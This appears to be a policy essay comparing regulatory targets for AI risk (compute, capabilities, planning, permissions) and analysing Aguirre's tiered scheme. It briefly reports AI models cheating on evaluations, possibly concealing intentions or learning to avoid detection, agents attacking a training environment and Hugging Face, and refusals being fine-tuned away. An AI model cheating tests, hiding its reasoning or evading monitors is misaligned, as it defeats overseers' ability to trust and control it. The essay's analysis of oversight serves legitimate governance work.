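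No scoring rule is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Someone worried about loss of control might take cheating more seriously than an honest success, since getting around a test environment is close to the ability they fear. Instructions also affect how often models cheat, so a developer could influence its model's score by rewording them.

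Longer tasks would extend the reliable range, but they are expensive to calibrate. To time three experts on each of 20 month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 60 months of skilled work. By the time the tasks were ready, they might already be too easy to measure newer models.

METR still used other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. A regulator could make the same kind of judgment, but a company that disagreed could challenge it in court more easily than a count of operations.

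The evaluation also shows the limits of outside checking. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without its usual restrictions and access to Sol's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat this arrangement as formal oversight. A law could give evaluators the same access without giving the developer a veto.

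### Looking for a planner

Compliance is hardest to measure for a rule against planners, because there is no accepted test of whether a network searches over outcomes. The researchers who found look-ahead in the chess network Leela had the complete network, a game with fixed rules and thousands of puzzles with known solutions. An inspector examining a commercial language model wouldn't know what its plans would look like inside the network, so failing to find any would be little evidence that the model doesn't plan.

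Written reasoning is easier to inspect, but inspecting it helps only while it reflects what the model is doing. METR approves of OpenAI not training models against their written reasoning, because such training could push them to conceal their intentions. METR also found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models might only have learned to avoid detection.

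Cohen's approach regulates how developers build the network, so regulators don't have to look inside it. An auditor could read the training code to see what earns reward and how long each training episode lasts. This seems more practical than a test for planning, and it could happen before the system exists. But a developer could get around a limit on episode length by training an agent in one-day episodes and having a second model score each day's work by its predicted effect on profits a year later. The training would still favour actions with good long-term results. To catch this, the auditor would have to understand the whole reward system, which the company may have an incentive to make complicated.

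### Permissions, logs and open-weight models

Permissions are much easier to check, because people set them and ordinary software enforces them. An inspector can try to place an order above a hospital agent's £500 limit and see whether the supplier's system rejects it. The result doesn't depend on the AI model's behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the model recognizes the test. The inspector can also compare the hospital's log with the supplier's, which makes it harder for the hospital to leave actions out of its log. Inspectors could use the same logs to check a limit like Osogami's on unsupervised steps.

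A barrier that works today may fail against a more capable model, as OpenAI discovered when its own agents attacked its training environment. Logs also record actions but not the reasons for them, so someone still has to notice when a series of permitted actions is harmful as a whole.

More fundamentally, all of this requires a cooperative operator. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run, and found that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These are mostly one researcher's judgments, though a second person rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

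The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters for anyone to download, so there may be no company between the user and the model. A user can run the model on private machines, connect it to any tool and keep no log. The user can also fine-tune it to remove the refusals and other protections that the developer trained into it. A rule that requires approval every 20 steps would still constrain a hospital or a bank, which has a reputation and assets to lose, but a criminal could ignore it.

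Model size helps regulators somewhat, for a while. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 400 gigabytes of memory, or at least five H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many people would have to rent those chips, and the cloud company could check who they are. But a model with 20 billion parameters fits on a good graphics card in a home computer, and smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3, does much better on a broad knowledge test.

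Controls can also sit outside the model. A bank can refuse a suspicious transfer whether a person or an open-weight agent requests it, and a company that makes DNA to order can screen its customers. These controls work only where someone has installed them. A regulator can apply rules to an open-weight model itself only before its release. No logs of real use exist then, so the regulator has to rely on capability tests, training records and compute.

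### The targets compared

| Target | Can a regulator measure it before harm? | Can an outsider check it? | Cheapest ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Yes in principle, from chip use and model size; current rules rely on developers' reports | Better training methods; longer reasoning after training |
| Inference compute | Partly, as the system runs | Only with help from whoever runs the model | Splitting work between accounts; reusing stored results |
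| Dangerous capabilities | Yes, before release, but a low score may be wrong | Yes, with good access to the model | Weak tests; a model that hides its ability |
| Time horizon | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Yes, but the result can depend on how testers score cheating | Instructions that change how often the model cheats |
| Long-term planning | No accepted test; training records are a substitute | Only with access to the training code and rewards | Short training episodes with rewards for predicted long-term results |
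| Access and permissions | Yes, before deployment | Yes, by trying forbidden actions and comparing logs | Running an open-weight or stolen model privately |

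## How the ranking of policies depends on the answers

A legislature that wants rules on both planning and capability still has to decide which to pass first, because drafting takes time and new agencies start with few staff. The best choice depends on how much of the risk comes from planning, how much risk each rule would remove, and how easily people could evade each rule.

### What each camp would do first

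People who think the danger lies mainly in planning would start with:

- limits on long-horizon agents, through either Cohen's ban on building the most capable ones or a cap on unsupervised actions
- funding for non-agentic research such as Scientist AI
- restrictions on access, so that agents can't reach payment systems, power grids or the code that trains their successors without permission

People who think it lies mainly in capability would start with:

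- reports on the compute used in large training runs
- dangerous-capability evaluations
- security for a model's weights (its parameters)
- conditions on release, such as filters that block dangerous questions about weapons

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for the capability approach. It called for standards for developers, registration and reporting, and ways to make developers comply. It argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that it is hard to stop people misusing a released model, and that capabilities spread. These reasons apply whether or not a model plans.

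People in the capability camp disagree about how far to rely on testing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted MIRI's treaty, would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, but they want a cap on training in force before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, they argue, governments would also have to control how people run it, which takes more invasive monitoring. People who would rather test models first accept this risk because they want to keep the models that pass.

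### A break-even model

A simple model shows how the ranking can change. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let

- s be the share of catastrophic risk that runs through search over outcomes
- a be the fraction of that share that an autonomy rule removes
- c be the fraction of all catastrophic risk that a capability rule removes

Both a and c are what remains after people have done their best to evade the rules. The autonomy rule removes s × a of the total risk, so it does better when

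s × a > c

Suppose the autonomy rule removes 60% of the risk from planners (a = 0.6) and the capability rule removes 30% of all risk (c = 0.3). The two rules are then equally good when planners account for half of the total risk (s = 0.5). If someone puts the risk from planners at 10% and the risk from everything else at 5%, s is about two-thirds, so the autonomy rule removes 40% of the total risk and the capability rule removes 30%. If the two estimates were swapped, the autonomy rule would remove only 20%, while the capability rule would still remove 30%.

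| a | c | The autonomy rule does better if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 (evasion halves a) | 0.3 | 1, so never |
| 0.6 | 0.15 (evasion halves c) | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 (evasion halves both) | 0.5 |

In the second row, even someone certain that all the risk comes from planners would have no reason to prefer the autonomy rule. But evasion changes the ranking only if one rule is easier to evade than the other, and which one is easier differs between a hospital that keeps logs and a criminal with an open-weight model.

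The model assumes that the autonomy rule does nothing about risk that doesn't involve planning, which is too pessimistic. Gradual loss of human influence, for example, requires AI systems to do people's jobs with little supervision. If the rule also removed 10% of the non-planning risk, the break-even in the first row would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

It also assumes that the capability rule works equally well against every kind of risk. A rule built around filters and tests for misuse might remove only 20% of the risk from planners but 40% of the other risk. In that case the autonomy rule would remove more risk when s is above 0.8, even with a at 0.3. So the "never" in the table isn't very robust.

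A better way to measure agency could raise a. Boddy and Joseph, in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), suggest training probes on a model's activations to detect how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. A developer could then shift the activations to strengthen or weaken each property. Regulators could set different maximum levels for different industries, with a hard ceiling for all of them.

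Boddy and Joseph haven't yet tested this on agents. Even if it works, anyone who controls the weights could turn the settings back up, so it would do more to prevent accidents at law-abiding companies than to stop criminals.

### Costs and overlap

The model ranks rules only by how much risk they remove and doesn't include the burdens they impose. This omission matters most to people who think the total risk is small. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a rule that removes 30% of that risk lowers the chance by three percentage points, which could justify large sacrifices. If the chance is 0.1%, the same rule lowers it by 0.03 points. Someone who believes the lower figure might reasonably choose less burdensome reporting requirements over either rule.

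Lost benefits also count against a policy. Cohen's ban would rule out capable long-term agents that might have been harmless. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the United States' technological lead.

A rule can also create risks. Strict control over AI chips gives power to whoever runs the system, and a government could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would end up controlling superintelligence, which they consider a much greater danger of authoritarian rule. This reply is strong only for someone who expects superintelligence soon.

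Finally, a legislature can pass both rules. If they work independently, together they remove

c + s × a − c × s × a

With c at 0.3, a at 0.6 and s at 0.5, the two rules together remove 51% of the risk. Each removes 30% alone, so adding the second removes a further 21%. The combined effect would be smaller if both rules mostly stopped the same systems. It could be larger because limiting capability makes it harder for agents to break through the barriers that an autonomy rule relies on.

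### Aguirre's combined scheme

Several proposals combine the two approaches. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, would license developers of models above certain compute thresholds and also prohibit capabilities such as unauthorised replication. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, has a more detailed plan. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks the worst risks come from systems that are strong in three properties at once:

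- Autonomy: the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or someone can easily make it do so, without much human oversight.
- Generality: it has a wide range of uses, including tasks its developer didn't specifically train it for, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong in intelligence but not in generality. The rules become stricter as a system gains more of these properties:

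| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus features such as an off-switch that nobody can remove |
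| 4 | Above a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

There are two caps, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. The second, which Aguirre equates to about 100,000 H100 chips, is meant to stop AI from operating too fast for people to control. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Both caps would stay in place until an international agreement lifted them.

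Aguirre counts compute more broadly than current laws do. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the small model's total includes the larger model's training. This addresses one of Osogami's objections to compute limits, which is that an agent can search for a long time and then train a model to give the answer immediately. An inspector would still have to trace where the training data came from.

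Aguirre would enforce the caps with controls built into the chips. A large cluster could perform only a certain amount of computation before needing a new signed permission, and withholding it would stop the model. The United States would begin by asking companies to pause training runs above the cap, then negotiate with China and other countries to create an international agency. The agency could lower the cap as training methods improve, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

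### Graded liability

New regulation is slow (the EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to law), so Aguirre wants legislators to change liability first. In the essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, he proposes strict liability for anyone who builds or operates a system strong in all three properties. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the company had been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

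A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow. A hospital's ordering agent would probably qualify as narrow, even if it worked unsupervised all night. A general agent with expert skills and free use of an entire corporate network probably wouldn't qualify for ordinary liability unless it used little enough compute. The company would therefore have a financial reason to limit the agent before a regulator required it.

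### Objections to the scheme

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion builds a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. Insurance could cover some of the difference, and Boddy and Joseph would make premiums depend on an agent's level of agency. But no insurer could pay for human extinction. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks in the long run, and wants regulation to take over.

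The three properties are also harder to separate than the tiers suggest. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone can *easily make it* act alone. This closes a loophole, but a capable language model is so easy to connect to tools that a leading chatbot would count as autonomous even if its developer sold it only to answer questions. For general-purpose models, Aguirre's "autonomy" is therefore mostly another measure of capability. Someone who sees planning as the main danger might find that the scheme barely rewards developers for building non-agentic systems. Even Scientist AI might not qualify as passive, since a short program could turn it into an agent.

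A system that gives excellent advice about weapons but can't act alone would not face strict liability, though it would still need a safety case if it were strong in the other two properties. Aguirre says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. This exception is sensible, but it implies that some capabilities are dangerous without the other properties.

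The caps are fairly loose. Suppose each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote 50 tokens a second, using a model that needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token. Together they would have used 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, about 1,400 times less than the cap and too little even to require a report. Aguirre designed the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, so the lower tiers would have to deal with agents like these.

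The training cap is 1,000 times higher than MIRI's, so it would leave room to train Scientist AI on a large scale. But the cap, like any fixed threshold, would weaken as training methods improved, so the agency would have to keep lowering it. Aguirre admits that compute might eventually become irrelevant, and that rules would then have to target risk or capability more directly.

Aguirre compares AI compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce. A skeptic can reply that uranium has only a few uses while AI chips have many, so monitoring them intrudes on far more people. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and concedes that his plan looks a lot like nationalizing computation. But he says inspectors would need only usage data from large clusters, not access to the models or to what people do with them.

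He also argues that people can get almost everything they want from "Tool AI", meaning systems that stay under human control. Keep the Future Human describes a Tool AI industry that is still enormous, with companies making smaller models better and more specialized instead of bigger. Gwern would doubt that customers would settle for tools if someone offered them agents, which is one reason the plan needs international enforcement.

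### Measures both camps can support

Some measures, such as reports on large training runs, are useful whatever the value of s. Cohen needs the reports to find out who has the resources to build a dangerous planner, and people worried about misuse need them to decide which models to test.

Securing model weights is also useful whether governance targets autonomy or raw capability, because a thief could use a stolen model to get advice about weapons, connect it to tools with no step limit, or remove the guardrail from a system like Scientist AI.

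Standards for evaluations can cover both kinds of danger too. In its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), METR asked the White House science office to have the US government lead work on standards for measuring weapons and hacking capabilities, as well as abilities that amplify other risks, including long-horizon autonomy and subverting human control. One team of evaluators could test for all of these during the same period of access. The two camps would disagree mainly about how much weight to give good results, since Cohen would give little to a capable planner's good behaviour in a test.

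In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by writers with very different expectations about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Larsen, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also supported independent audits, whistleblower protection, public reporting by developers and more technical expertise in government.

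Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Larsen and Lifland mainly about how fast AI will change the world, not about planning versus capability. Still, they prefer different targets. Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what AI systems have the power to do, while Larsen and Lifland support limits on pretraining. Their agreement about critical systems may not last as AI improves, because the *AI 2027* group thinks it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once there is rigorous evidence that it is safe.

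Audits and incident reports also help regulators choose between the capability rule and the autonomy rule. Suppose a regulator thinks s is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, with a at 0.6 and c at 0.3. Either rule would remove 30% of the risk on average. If the regulator could learn s before choosing, it would pick the capability rule when s is 0.2, removing 30%, and the autonomy rule when s is 0.8, removing 48%, for an average of 39%. Reports would never reveal s exactly, but they could show how often serious harm comes from people following a model's advice and how often it comes from agents acting alone.

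Tracking AI chips has narrower support. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development, perhaps spreading it over a decade (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and know where all existing ones are (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*). This would help enforce either Cohen's ban or a cap on training. But Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep AI in few hands, so they might well reject controls on who can get chips, even though they accept audits and limits on access.
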